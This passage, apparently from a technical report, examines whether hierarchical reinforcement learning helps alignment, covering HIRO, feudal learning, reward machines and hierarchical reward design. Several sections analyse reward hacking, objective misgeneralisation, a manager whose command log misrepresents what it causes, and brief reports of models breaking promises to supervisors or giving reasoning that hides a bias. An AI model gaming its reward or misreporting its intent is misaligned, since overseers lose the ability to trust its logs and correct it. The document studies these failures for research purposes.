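Any upper-level policy and its options together form a rule for choosing elementary actions, and a flat agent could follow the same rule if it kept track of which option would be running. Sutton and colleagues note that adding options to the elementary actions leaves the best achievable return unchanged. Options can therefore affect which behaviour an agent learns easily, and they also limit what it can do if the designers remove the elementary actions. But options give the agent no information about which of two equally rewarded goals its designers intended.

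### A manager and a worker

In the other design, the upper level sets a target and the lower level learns to reach it. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* tested an early version, called feudal learning, in a maze divided into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on. A manager responsible for a large area issued a command such as "go south", and the level below had to learn how to carry it out.

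The arrangement has two rules. Under *reward hiding*, a worker receives reward for carrying out its command, even if the command was a mistake, and gets nothing if it disobeys, even if disobeying achieves the manager's goal. Under *information hiding*, each level receives only the information it needs, so the manager does not get the details of the route and the worker is not told the manager's own task.

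Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to simulated four-legged robots that had to walk through mazes and push blocks. Their system, HIRO, works as follows:

1. Every $c$ steps, the manager observes the state $s_t$ and outputs a subgoal $g_t$, which is a desired change in the state.
2. The worker observes the state and the subgoal, and chooses an elementary action.
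3. The worker receives a subgoal reward, which is higher the closer the new state is to the target:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2.$$

4. The system recalculates the subgoal as $s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$, so that the target stays in the same place as the robot moves.
5. After $c$ steps, the manager receives the sum of the task rewards from that period and sets a new subgoal.

Suppose the warehouse robot stands at position (2, 3) and the manager outputs (5, 0), so the target is (7, 3). A step to (3, 3) leaves the robot 4 units away, so the worker receives −4 and the remaining subgoal becomes (4, 0). A step to (2, 4) would have earned −5.1. The reward does not depend on parcels, so the worker can learn to reach targets before the robot has delivered any.

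HIRO also reuses old experience, but the worker keeps changing, so a subgoal that once sent the robot left might now send it right. Nachum and colleagues therefore relabel the manager's old decisions. For each stored period, they compare ten candidate subgoals and keep the one that would make the current worker most likely to repeat the recorded actions. The manager thus learns what a subgoal causes the current worker to do, which may differ from what the subgoal appears to specify.

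*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two designs by their rewards. In both, the upper level learns from the task reward, but a worker under a manager also has a separate subgoal reward, which the options design doesn't require. The distinction is less clear in practice. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, much of the research on learning options has looked for good subgoal rewards to train them with. Some workers also receive the task reward, as in the video-game system described in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017).

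| Design | Reward for the upper level | Reward for the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Options written by hand | Task reward, added up until the option ends | None, because the designers write the policy |
| Options learned together with the upper level | The same | Task reward |
| Feudal learning | Reward from the level above, or from the task at the top | Reward for carrying out the command |
| HIRO | Task reward, summed over $c$ steps | Distance-based subgoal reward |
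| FeUdal Networks | Task reward | Task reward plus a weighted subgoal reward |

Nachum and colleagues and Vezhnevets and colleagues both report that options learned as in the second row tend to degenerate. Either one option runs for the whole task, or the upper level switches options at every step. In both cases the agent behaves like a flat agent, so a claim that hierarchy improved an agent's goals should include how long its options last.

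### Forty decisions instead of a thousand

In a task of 1,000 steps with a single reward at the end, a flat agent makes 1,000 decisions before it receives the reward. A manager that sets a subgoal every 25 steps makes only 40 decisions, and each worker has to plan only 25 steps ahead. This makes it easier to find out which decisions led to the reward.

It does not make the reward count for more. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward after 1,000 steps has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. In an exact semi-Markov process, the manager discounts by $0.99^{25}$, or 0.78, at each decision. Over 40 decisions this gives

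$$\left(0.99^{25}\right)^{40} = 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

The chain of decisions is 25 times shorter, but the objective has the same horizon as before.

Many systems don't discount in this exact way. In the formulas in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023), the manager adds up the rewards within each period without discounting them, then applies the discount factor once per decision. With a factor of 0.99, the final reward has a weight of $0.99^{40}$, or about 0.67, which is more than 15,000 times its weight under exact discounting.

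A manager of this kind has a different objective from a flat agent with the same discount factor, because rewards far in the future count for much more in it. If it behaves better over a long task, the longer horizon, rather than the hierarchy, could be the reason. A fair comparison would give the flat agent a discount factor of about 0.9996 per step, so that a reward after 1,000 steps has a weight of 0.67, as it does for the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues' design allows the manager and the worker to have different discount factors, so a tester should ask for both.

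### When dividing the task gives no advantage

Some flat agents can do without subgoals. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive a target state as an input and have to reach it. They call a policy *planning invariant* if it takes the same action whether its input is the final target $g$ or a waypoint $w$ that a planner has chosen on the way there:

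$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, w).$$

For such a policy, breaking up the task "confers no advantage", since it already acts as if it had the waypoints.

Myers and colleagues prove that such policies exist. Their example policies choose the action that most reduces an estimated distance to the target. This distance $d$ must obey the triangle inequality, $d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$, so going through a waypoint is never shorter than the direct route. They also prove that if such a policy is optimal for all nearby targets, it is optimal for distant ones. The proof repeatedly doubles the range. If the policy is optimal for every target within 25 steps, it is also optimal for every target within 50, because the halfway point of a 50-step route is 25 steps away. Six doublings extend the range from 25 steps to 1,600.

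This *horizon generalisation* requires the policy to be optimal for nearby targets everywhere in the state space, and the agent must never encounter a state outside that space. The Monster Gridworld agent trained on 25-step episodes had almost never seen the game without monsters, so the theorem would not have covered it. Workers in a hierarchy might do better there, because their 25-step periods can come from any part of a 200-step run. But the benefit would come from training on long runs, and flat agents trained on 100 or 200 steps also stopped going out of their way for shields.

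The theorem also assumes that someone has supplied the right target. It gives conditions under which a flat agent can reach distant targets as well as a hierarchical one can, but it cannot show that either agent would choose the intended target by itself.

### The alignment case for hierarchy

One argument for hierarchy as an alignment measure is that people can read the subgoals. If the manager's log shows "go to bay 2" for a parcel labelled bay 4, a supervisor can stop the robot before it moves.

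The log's readability depends on the design. HIRO's subgoals are positions of the robot's body and limbs, so a person can draw them on a map. In FeUdal Networks, a subgoal is a direction in a space of internal features that the network has learned. Vezhnevets and colleagues could still interpret some of these directions. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, they looked for the later moment in play that best matched each subgoal, and the most frequent matches were useful waypoints in the first room. To keep the subgoals meaningful, they avoided training both levels together on the task reward, which they write would have turned the subgoals into mere internal variables.

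Even a readable subgoal may not show why the manager chose it. When the label is 4 and only bay 4 is lit, a manager that follows the label and one that follows the lamp would both issue the command "Go to bay 4". Telling them apart from the log again requires a distinguishing environment, where the label and the lamp indicate different bays.

Reward hiding also restricts the worker, which is not rewarded for the outcome of the whole task and so has little incentive in training to develop long-term aims of its own. But reward hiding also trains the worker to follow a mistaken manager's instructions as readily as a correct one's. Dayan and Hinton present this as an advantage, because the worker can become skilled before the manager has learned anything useful.

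Dayan and Hinton's maze experiment shows that a hierarchical agent's lower levels can keep working while its higher levels pursue an outdated goal. After the agent had learned to reach a goal in a 32-by-32 maze, they moved the goal. The lower levels could still navigate the maze, but the agent explored efficiently only after it had slowly learned to stop searching the old location. This resembles objective misgeneralisation because the agent kept both its skills and its old destination. It is weak evidence about hierarchy, though, because the agent had no information that the goal had moved, and a flat agent would also have had to unlearn the old location.

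The feudal agent also learned more than its task required, including how to make large moves that did not help it reach the current goal. Broader skills reduce capability failures, but they also help the agent pursue the wrong goal if the manager has one.

To improve performance, some designers give workers information about the wider task. Vezhnevets and colleagues added the task reward to the worker's subgoal reward, and described this as a softer approach than hiding the task reward from the worker. Wang and colleagues used the manager's estimates of future reward to guide the worker, so that it doesn't get stuck in places that look good only in the short term. Both changes weaken the argument that workers are safe because they have no information about the wider task.

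Hierarchy should also make testing faster. A tester can give the worker a command directly and watch it for 25 steps, so 40 such tests take no more steps than one full run. But even a worker that carries out 99% of its commands correctly will complete all 40 commands in a run only 67% of the time, if its errors are independent. A manager also learns with a particular worker, and replacing that worker can change what the manager's commands do. A team that retrains one level therefore has to test the two together again.

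Finally, people can use subgoals to supply knowledge that training would not provide. Qian and colleagues point out that people naturally describe long tasks as a series of smaller ones, and their method turns such descriptions into rewards. The hallway options supplied this kind of knowledge and made planning much faster. But they also made it impossible to reach a goal in the middle of a room, so limiting an agent's options to exclude the wrong behaviour can exclude the right behaviour too.

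### Two levels, two possible wrong goals

A manager and a worker can each learn a proxy objective. Suppose the robot's manager has correctly learned to command "go to bay 4" when a parcel is labelled for bay 4. In training, the commanded bay was always lit, so the worker could have learned "go to the lit bay" instead of "go to the commanded bay". If so, when the manager commands bay 4 in the working warehouse but only bay 2 is lit, the robot will go to bay 2, and the manager's log alone won't show the error.

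The worker's reward was correct here, since it was given only for reaching the commanded bay. But as with a flat agent, training never included a case that distinguished the two goals. Dayan and Hinton's account of commands helps explain how this can happen. After learning, a command has no meaning for the worker beyond its effect on the worker's choices.

If commanding bay 4 reliably produces a delivery to bay 2, a manager that learns from results may begin to command bay 4 whenever it needs a delivery to bay 2. The agent then earns full reward even though its log shows the wrong bay. HIRO's relabelling would help the manager learn this substitution, because it matches subgoals to the actions they cause. This is an inference from how the method works, and Nachum and colleagues do not report such a case.

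A blog post, *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, describes how errors could accumulate from one level to the next. In its example, an agent is meant to reach the exit of a maze but learns to go to position (10, 10), because the exit is always there. The agent then creates a procedure to find routes, and that procedure learns to get as far as possible from the starting corner. All three goals lead to the same place in a maze that ends at (10, 10), but they could lead to three different places in a larger maze with the exit elsewhere. The example shows why checking one level is not enough, although the post is about procedures that a network creates while it runs, not levels that designers have built. Its author later called the post "pretty confused".

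### Plans in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger claim for readable plans. They discuss language agents, in which a program repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The model uses these records to write a plan, which guides the agent's actions. Such an agent is not necessarily trained with hierarchical reinforcement learning, but its written plan serves the same purpose as a manager's subgoals.

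They apply the argument to Keys and Chests. Designers can tell a language agent that its goal is to open chests and that keys are useful for this. They argue that the agent would collect only as many keys as it needed, because a model such as GPT-4 understands that spare keys are worthless. In the maze with the yellow line, the designers could tell the agent whether colour or shape matters, even if the two had always appeared together.

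This argument correctly identifies information that a reward alone lacks, since the sentence "keys are only for opening chests" distinguishes two goals that the training mazes do not. However, the language model was also trained, and it can introduce a misgeneralised goal of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite InstructGPT's advice on stealing as a possible example.

One reply to the worry that the model might have hidden goals is that it has no information that its answers control an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs. On this argument, the model could follow a secret long-term plan only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

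The first part of this reply no longer fits many agents. The models in the trading simulation, for example, had instructions and tools that made it clear they were acting as agents. A misgeneralised goal also does not require a plan stored in memory, because a tendency to do whatever a grader rewards can arise from the weights at every step and leave nothing suspicious in the records.

A plan can also fail to control what the agent does, as when the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise to a supervisor. Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave reasoning that left out a bias in the prompt that had affected their answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not much troubled by this finding, because they thought a language agent would not receive biased prompts and they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But a long run can introduce bias without anyone intending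 it. The messages from stakeholders and employees in the trading simulation were that kind of influence.

A tester can check whether a plan affects what the agent does by editing the plan. If the plan reads "open the north chest, then stop", the tester changes "north" to "south" and leaves everything else alone. If the agent still opens the north chest, something other than the written plan is guiding it. If it goes south, the plan has at least some control over that decision. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest having a second model grade each plan before the agent acts, but this helps only to the extent that the agent follows the plan.

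### Keys and Chests with two levels

A thought experiment shows what hierarchy does and does not add to the Keys and Chests agent. The agent has a manager that chooses between two commands, "fetch a key" and "open a chest", and a worker that carries out either one perfectly in 8 steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens. The timings are invented, but the numbers of keys and chests come from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version.

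One manager, the *collector*, fetches keys until none are left and then opens chests. Another, the *counter*, fetches a key only if there are keys left and it holds fewer keys than there are unopened chests. Otherwise, it opens a chest.

| Maze | Collector | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 keys, 10 chests | Fetches 3 keys, opens 3 chests | Fetches 3 keys, opens 3 chests |
| Test: 10 keys, 3 chests | Fetches 10 keys, opens 3 chests | Fetches 3 keys, opens 3 chests |

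In training, the two managers give the same six commands in the same order, so they receive the same reward at the same time, and no amount of this training can favour the counter. If networks prefer simpler rules, as Langosco and colleagues expect, the collector may be more likely than the counter, because it doesn't need to count. A flat agent has the same problem, and giving it a manager and a worker doesn't change that.

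Hierarchy makes the failure easier to see in the test maze. With a discount factor of 0.999, the collector's return there is only 5.5% lower than the counter's, which a tester could easily overlook, but the log of commands shows seven needless trips for keys. If a single "fetch a key" command never ended, the fault would more likely be in the worker. It might be heading for the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, as Langosco and colleagues' flat agent occasionally did.

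Preventing the failure requires adding information that distinguishes the two managers. A penalty of 0.1 for every key beyond the number the agent can use would have no effect in the original training mazes, because neither manager ever picks up a spare key there.

Suppose instead that a tenth of the training mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests. Without the penalty, the collector's average return is about 0.5% below the counter's, so a training run that stops within 1% of the best return could still produce a collector. With the penalty, the gap grows to 2.8%, and such a run could not produce one. A flat agent could also benefit from these mazes and the penalty.

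Some information is easier to add to a hierarchy. The designers could change the initiation set of "fetch a key" so that the command is unavailable once the agent holds as many keys as there are unopened chests. This restriction would never apply in training, so the manager might still learn the collector's rule, but it would have to stop at three keys in the test maze. The restriction blocks the behaviour without correcting the goal, and it works only because the designers already suspected this proxy. If keys also opened doors in a later version of the game, the restriction could stop the agent from collecting keys it needed.

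A designer could also hide a known proxy from the manager. For example, a warehouse manager that cannot see the lamps cannot learn to follow them. Dayan and Hinton hid information to make learning faster. However, hiding information can also remove what the manager needs. If the Keys and Chests manager saw only whether any keys and chests were left, and not how many, it could not follow the counter's rule even with ideal training mazes. Collecting surplus keys would then be a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

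## Writing a separate reward for each level

In the Keys and Chests thought experiment, the hierarchical agent improved only when its designers said more about what they wanted. Qian and colleagues offer a systematic way to do this, in which a language model turns people's descriptions into one reward function for the manager and another for the worker. *The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) uses a hierarchy of networks to detect and reduce reward hacking. Both proposals explicitly present hierarchy as a means to alignment.

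### Two reward functions

Qian and colleagues' *low-level reward*, $r_L(s,o,a)$, specifies how the agent should carry out a subtask. It depends on the state $s$, the option $o$ the agent is carrying out and the elementary action $a$. Their *high-level reward*, $r_H(o^-,s,o)$, specifies which subtask should come next. It depends on the previous option $o^-$, the state $s$ and the option $o$ the agent chooses next.

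The designers add these terms to the usual rewards, which are the task reward $r_{\rm opt}$ for the manager and the subgoal reward $r_p$ for the worker:

$$r_H = r_{\rm opt}(s,o) + \tilde r_H(o^-,s,o), \qquad r_L = r_p(s,o,a) + \tilde r_L(s,o,a).$$

When the instructions change, only the added terms have to change. The alternative, a *flat reward* $\tilde r(s,a)$, depends only on the state and the elementary action.

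### An order that a flat reward cannot express

Suppose the warehouse robot should alternate between fragile and heavy parcels, and the staff keep both shelves full. After every delivery, the robot stands at the same bay with an empty gripper, a state we call $s^*$.

| Last delivery | Wanted next | What a flat reward would need | A high-level reward that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Heavy | More for heading to the heavy shelf | 1 for "fetch heavy", 0 for "fetch fragile" |
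| Heavy | Fragile | More for heading to the fragile shelf | 0 for "fetch heavy", 1 for "fetch fragile" |

A flat reward gives each action in $s^*$ a single number, so it cannot satisfy both rows. Later rewards don't help, because the best total the robot can earn from $s^*$ onwards also depends only on $s^*$. At best, the robot is indifferent to the order.

Qian and colleagues' proof has the same form, using two sequences of subtasks, $o_1 \to o_2$ and $o_1' \to o_2'$, whose first subtasks end in the same state. A second proof covers how the agent carries out a subtask. In one of their tests, the agent should keep away from a stool when fetching an egg but not when fetching an apple. Until the agent picks something up, the state can be the same in both cases, so a flat reward has to be the same too.

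Any flat reward can be rewritten as a hierarchical one that ignores the options. Hierarchical rewards are therefore strictly more expressive.

### Adding memory closes the gap

Both proofs depend on information that is missing from the state. If the warehouse robot's state included the type of the last parcel, $s^*$ would become two states, and a flat reward could express the alternation. Qian and colleagues include this kind of information in their own model of the manager, whose state consists of the previous option and the state of the environment. The difference in what the rewards can express therefore comes from memory, and a hierarchy is one way to supply it.

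A *reward machine* is another. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a small device with a finite number of internal states. A *labelling function* $L$ reports which relevant events have just happened, such as "delivered a fragile parcel". The machine uses the report to change its state $u$ and pay a reward:

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(u_t, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big), \qquad r_t = \delta_r\big(u_t, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big).$$

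For the alternating robot, the machine needs a starting state and two others, "last was fragile" and "last was heavy". In "last was fragile", delivering a heavy parcel gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to "last was heavy". The reward depends on history given the warehouse state alone, but it is an ordinary reward over pairs $(s,u)$, so a flat agent that observes both can learn the order. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a machine gives a reward of 1 after an agent has reached a red triangle, a green object and a blue object that isn't a triangle, in that order.

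A reward machine could enforce the stool rule for a flat agent, even though the agent has no option that shows which object it is going to fetch. The machine would record that the agent went near the stool and apply the penalty if the agent then picked up an egg. The penalty would arrive later, which could slow down learning.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines cannot count without an upper bound, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) adds that standard ones cannot represent noisy rewards. But reward machines can track more history than the high-level reward above, which tracks only one previous option. For example, the rule "Once you have visited bay 5, never go to bay 2" needs a longer memory unless the state already records the visit. A reward machine can enforce this rule with one extra internal state.

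Besides the reward, the policy needs to know which subgoal is active. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward machines from instructions and trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once. The agent did well only when it received both the machine's rewards and a description of the machine's current state. With the rewards alone, it struggled because it couldn't tell which subgoal was active.

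The labelling function can also introduce errors. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a model that interprets images to label events, so that nobody has to program the labels for each environment. A wrong label can put the machine in the wrong state, so the system keeps a probability for every state the machine could be in. If the labels are wrong often enough, the reward is misspecified even if the machine encodes the instructions perfectly.

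Qian and colleagues did not compare their method with reward machines. They argue that research on reward machines has aimed at faster learning, and that it is still unclear how easily people can specify the machines.

### From an instruction to a trained agent

Their method, Language to Hierarchical Rewards, works as follows:

1. It gives a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, a description of the task, parts of the environment's code, a list of the options and actions, and the user's instruction.
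2. The language model writes eight versions of the low-level term. The method discards programs that have syntax errors or refer to unavailable variables.
3. It trains a worker with each remaining version and keeps the workers that complete their subgoals well enough.
4. The language model writes eight versions of the high-level term, and the method trains a manager with each valid one, on top of one of the workers it kept.
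5. It returns the pairs that earn enough task reward.

These steps check that the agent can do its task, but not that it follows the instruction. Someone still has to watch the finished agents and choose among them.

The size of the added term matters too. In iTHOR, a simulated household, the agent had to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between them. Its tendency to alternate had proved highly sensitive to the size of the bonus, so Qian and colleagues included guidance on the size in the language model's prompt. They specified a task reward of 10 per delivery and a penalty of 0.1 per step, and explained that fetching or delivering an object could take 30 steps. They asked for a bonus well above the total step penalty but below the task reward, which means between 3 and 10, and the model chose 8.

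The programs in the paper's appendix show how flat rewards failed. In Rescue World, a grid where a robot delivers food and medical supplies, the user wanted the robot to finish one type before starting the other. The hierarchical program compared the previous option with the next one. The flat program had no record of the last delivery, so it set the last type to −1, with a comment that the value was to be inferred from context. No object has type −1, so the robot never received the bonus.

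The flat program for iTHOR had a worse fault because, at the start of an episode, it gave a reward of 5 for every attempt to pick up or put down an object, whether or not the attempt succeeded. An agent could stand still, repeat the action and collect more reward in three steps than from a delivery. This is reward misspecification, and it encourages reward hacking.

All the prompts told the language model not to store information between calls. But the hierarchical programs received the previous option as an input and the flat ones did not, so the experiments compared rewards that had a short memory with rewards that had none.

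### What the experiments found

Qian and colleagues tested three environments. Rescue World and iTHOR each involved eight subtasks, which lasted up to about 10 steps in Rescue World and 30 in iTHOR. The worker was also instructed to avoid danger zones while delivering supplies in Rescue World and to avoid the stool on egg errands in iTHOR. In the third environment, Kitchen, the agent made a salad in five subtasks and had to chop the tomato, onion and lettuce in that order. Kitchen's workers were ready-made, so only the manager needed a new reward.

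Every agent in the study was hierarchical, including those trained with flat rewards, so the results cannot show whether a hierarchical agent is better aligned than a flat one. The table gives the percentage of trained policies that followed all the instructions perfectly, as measured by the researchers' hand-written rewards.

| Environment | No added reward | Flat, by GPT-4o | Hierarchical, by GPT-4o | Flat, by experts | Hierarchical, by experts |
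|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69% | 0% | 80% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The GPT-4o columns leave out policies that failed at the task itself. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates for each method and environment, so the 69% in Rescue World must be 9 policies out of 13, or 38% of the original 24. In Kitchen, 13 of the 24 hierarchical candidates led to a perfect policy, compared with one of the flat candidates.

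Expressiveness is only part of the explanation. In Kitchen, a flat reward can express the chopping order because chopped ingredients stay visible, and the experts' flat reward worked every time. GPT-4o usually failed to write a working flat reward because it had to infer from coordinates what the agent was chopping. With options, it could refer directly to "chop onion". For a designer who relies on a language model, being able to refer to options directly may matter more than the proofs.

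The Rescue World result may also be partly due to how the experts wrote their flat reward. Qian and colleagues say that no flat reward can capture the instruction to finish one type first. But if every episode starts with two items of each type, like the map in their prompt, the designers could give a bonus when the robot picks up the last item of one type while two of the other remain. Only a robot that delivers both items of one type first can earn this bonus. Such a robot never reaches the state with one item of each type left, where a flat reward would need memory.

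The iTHOR scores are weak in a different way, because they only counted time near the stool on egg errands. Agents trained on the experts' flat reward got a perfect score for avoiding the stool, but they avoided it on every errand, including apple errands, where the detour was unnecessary. A tester would have to look at the apple errands separately to detect this.

Qian and colleagues also asked people to judge the agents. They recruited 40 participants through Prolific, an online service, and kept the responses of the 30 who passed attention checks, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. Participants watched videos of agents that had completed the task and, without being told how each agent was trained, rated from 1 to 5 how well its behaviour fitted the instructions.

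| Instruction | Flat reward | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: finish one type first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Both methods received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones. A robot's load is part of the state, so a flat reward can easily penalise the robot for entering a zone while carrying something.

### Why this is evidence about specification

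Qian and colleagues' results show that hierarchical rewards helped designers express what they wanted, which addresses reward misspecification. But they report no test in which conditions changed after training, so we can't tell from their results whether the agents would keep the intended objective in a new situation.

Creus Castanver and colleagues went further, randomly changing the layout between episodes in some experiments. Without more training, one of their trained agents also solved a new task made up of familiar subgoals. These tests show that skills carried over, but they were not designed to check whether an agent was pursuing the intended objective or a proxy.

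Rescue World could provide such a test. A manager might learn the intended rule, "fetch the same type as last time, if any are left", or the proxy "fetch whichever type has fewer items left". With two items of each type, both rules lead to the same choices after the first delivery. Changing the starting numbers wouldn't distinguish the rules either, because a manager that follows the proxy starts with the smaller group and finishes it before moving on.

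The number of items waiting would have to change during the run. Suppose the robot has delivered one food item, leaving one food item and two medical items, and the tester adds two more food items. The manager should then choose food under the intended rule, but would choose medical supplies under the proxy. The manager's reward was correct throughout training, and the manager could observe the previous option, but episodes without new arrivals did not favour the intended rule over the proxy.

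### A claimed 34% fall in reward hacking

Sahoo and Junkin's system, Mechanistically Interpretable Task Decomposition, has a planner that produces goals at several levels of detail, a coordinator that passes them on, and four executors that do the low-level work. These parts are built like GPT-2, an early language model. Sahoo and Junkin aim to detect reward hacking by examining the activity inside the parts, before the hacking shows up in the system's behaviour.

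Sahoo and Junkin report in their abstract that breaking tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduced reward hacking by 34% across four types of failure, but they do not give the baseline. In their results, hacking is most common at about 4 to 8 steps and least common at 12 to 25. Taken at face value, this means that breaking a task into only a few steps would increase hacking. The system's published settings are for 2, 4, 8 and 16 subdivisions, and only 16 falls in the recommended range.

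The data are also a poor match for the claim. The paper's subtitle refers to embodied AI, meaning systems such as robots, but the researchers trained the system on 1,000 samples of dialogue and tested it on 50 more, with no environment to act in. They report that each type of failure had between about 0 and 25 test samples. If a type had 25 samples in each of two conditions and hacking fell from 50% to 33%, a relative fall of 34%, the difference would be about four samples, and the 17-point gap would have a standard error of 14 points.

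The system labels a layer of the network as "reward tampering" when the layer's average activity and a detection score both exceed set thresholds, but this does not establish that the system earned a high reward while failing at the real task. A deeper decomposition could also reduce the average activity, and with it the number of labels, without changing any replies. Sahoo and Junkin chose the thresholds using validation data and acknowledge the risk of overfitting.

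Sahoo and Junkin also report a correlation of −0.283 on the test samples between the proxy reward (here, the flawed reward the system optimised) and the true reward. Replies that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other, the opposite of what a successful remedy should produce. If the figure comes from all 50 samples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.52 to just below zero. They give no figure for a similar model without the hierarchy, so the correlation does not show whether the hierarchy helped or hurt.

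They also score how far the executors agree and define the risk of hacking as 1 minus this score. The score was 0.164 for every test sample, so the risk was always 0.836 and could not distinguish a hacked reply from an honest one.

Sahoo and Junkin concede that the link between decomposition and hacking is correlational and could reflect limits on the network's capacity. They plan to remove parts of the system one at a time to separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of depth. For now, the paper is a proposal for what to measure, and the 34% figure can't be used as evidence that hierarchy reduces reward hacking. The figure would be weak evidence about objective misgeneralisation in any case, because that can occur when the reward has no flaw to exploit.

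### What to write down before training

A designer who writes a separate reward for each level should record more than each level's instruction. The table shows an example record for the warehouse robot, which now has to finish one type of parcel before starting another and stay out of a marked zone while carrying a parcel.

| | Manager | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Finish one type of parcel before starting the other | Keep out of the marked zone while carrying a parcel |
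| What the reward and the policy must both observe | The type just delivered and the parcels left | The current command, the load, the robot's position and the zone |
| Size of the added term | More than the extra travel it should justify, less than the reward for a delivery | More than the cost of a detour, less than the reward for reaching the commanded bay |
| When the agent may depart from the instruction | No parcels of that type are left | Never; if every route is blocked, stop and report it |
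| A proxy that would earn the same reward in training | Fetch the type with fewer parcels left | Avoid the aisle where the zone has always been |
| Distinguishing environment | More parcels of the first type arrive during the run | The zone moves to another aisle |

The last two rows matter most for objective misgeneralisation, and designers still have to fill them in when they use a more expressive reward function. If they do this before training, they can include some of the distinguishing environments in the training episodes and keep others for testing.

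The record should also state how to resolve conflicts between the levels. Suppose the manager correctly sends the worker to a bay that the worker can reach only through the marked zone. The manager's reward favours the delivery, but the worker's rule forbids the route. The designers have to decide which level takes priority, and the manager needs to receive the worker's report that the route is blocked, or it may keep issuing the same command.

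## Checking that each level does its job

A hierarchical agent can succeed even if its manager contributes nothing, because the worker may have learned the whole task by itself. It can also fail with a capable worker if the manager keeps setting subgoals the worker cannot reach. A tester cannot identify either fault from the overall success rate, and so has to check each level separately.

| Question | What the tester does | Sign of a fault |
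|---|---|---|
| Does the manager matter? | Replace its subgoals with random ones, or train a flat agent on the same rewards | Success stays the same |
| Can the worker learn from subgoals? | Withdraw its access to the task reward | Learning fails |
| Does the worker do the work? | Compare its subgoal reward with a separate measure of the result | High subgoal reward, poor result |
| Are the subgoals any good? | Record how often the worker reaches them, and whether the task is then nearer completion | The worker rarely reaches them, or gains nothing by it |

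These checks measure performance, and an agent can pass them without having learned the intended objective. The collector from the Keys and Chests thought experiment would pass all four. Its manager influences its behaviour, its worker needs no task reward, the worker does fetch keys, and every key in the training mazes opens a chest. The checks are still worth doing first, because a manager that doesn't influence the agent's behaviour cannot have improved the agent's goal.

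### Removing the manager

The small game TreasureDash shows what a useful manager adds. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) puts an agent in a hallway with piles of gold on one side and a staircase on the other. The agent has 40 steps. Each piece of gold is worth 1 point, and reaching the staircase is worth 20 points and ends the episode. An agent that only gathers gold gets 20 points, and so does one that walks straight to the stairs. The best plan is to gather 8 pieces of gold in the first 16 steps and then walk to the stairs in the remaining 24, for a total of 28 points.

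Scalable Option Learning (SOL) had one option rewarded for gold and another rewarded for reaching the stairs. Its manager chose which option to run and for how many steps, from 1 to 128. The manager ran the gold option for exactly 16 steps. SOL scored close to 28 points, and neither option could earn more than 20 alone, so the manager accounts for the other 8 or so.

Removing the manager usually removes the option rewards too, and these may contain useful knowledge. Henaff and colleagues compared four kinds of agent to separate the effect of the manager from that of the option rewards.

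| | Task reward only | Task reward and option rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Ordinary flat agent | Flat agent trained on a weighted sum of all the rewards |
| Hierarchical | Manager and options all trained on the task reward | SOL |

They tried all four agents in a maze where the agent starts near the goal but on the wrong side of a wall. The reward is the change in straight-line distance to the goal, so the agent has to lose reward at first to get round the wall. SOL had four options that each earned reward for moving in a particular direction and a fifth that earned the task reward. It reached the goal in roughly 70% of episodes, while the other three agents stayed at zero. In this maze, neither the hierarchy nor the extra rewards helped without the other.

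Henaff and colleagues designed this maze because flat agents had solved all the standard ones when trained for long enough. The result therefore shows that a hierarchy can make the difference, but not how often it does.

Training three extra agents takes a lot of compute. A check that takes less is to give the already trained worker subgoals that the same manager issued in a different episode. These subgoals are of a familiar kind but don't fit the current situation. If the success rate doesn't fall, the worker is probably ignoring its subgoals.

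### Withdrawing the task reward from the worker

A student course project from 2026, for example, tested agents on PickCube, a task in which a simulated robot arm must grasp a cube and move it to a target. The students compared a flat agent with HIRO, in which a worker earns reward for approaching the manager's subgoals, and with several variants of HIRO. The table gives each agent's best result in its first 500,000 training steps.

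| Agent | Success rate | Evaluation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Original HIRO | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| HIRO with compressed subgoals | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| HIRO with compressed subgoals and extra rewards | 1.00 | 0.71 |

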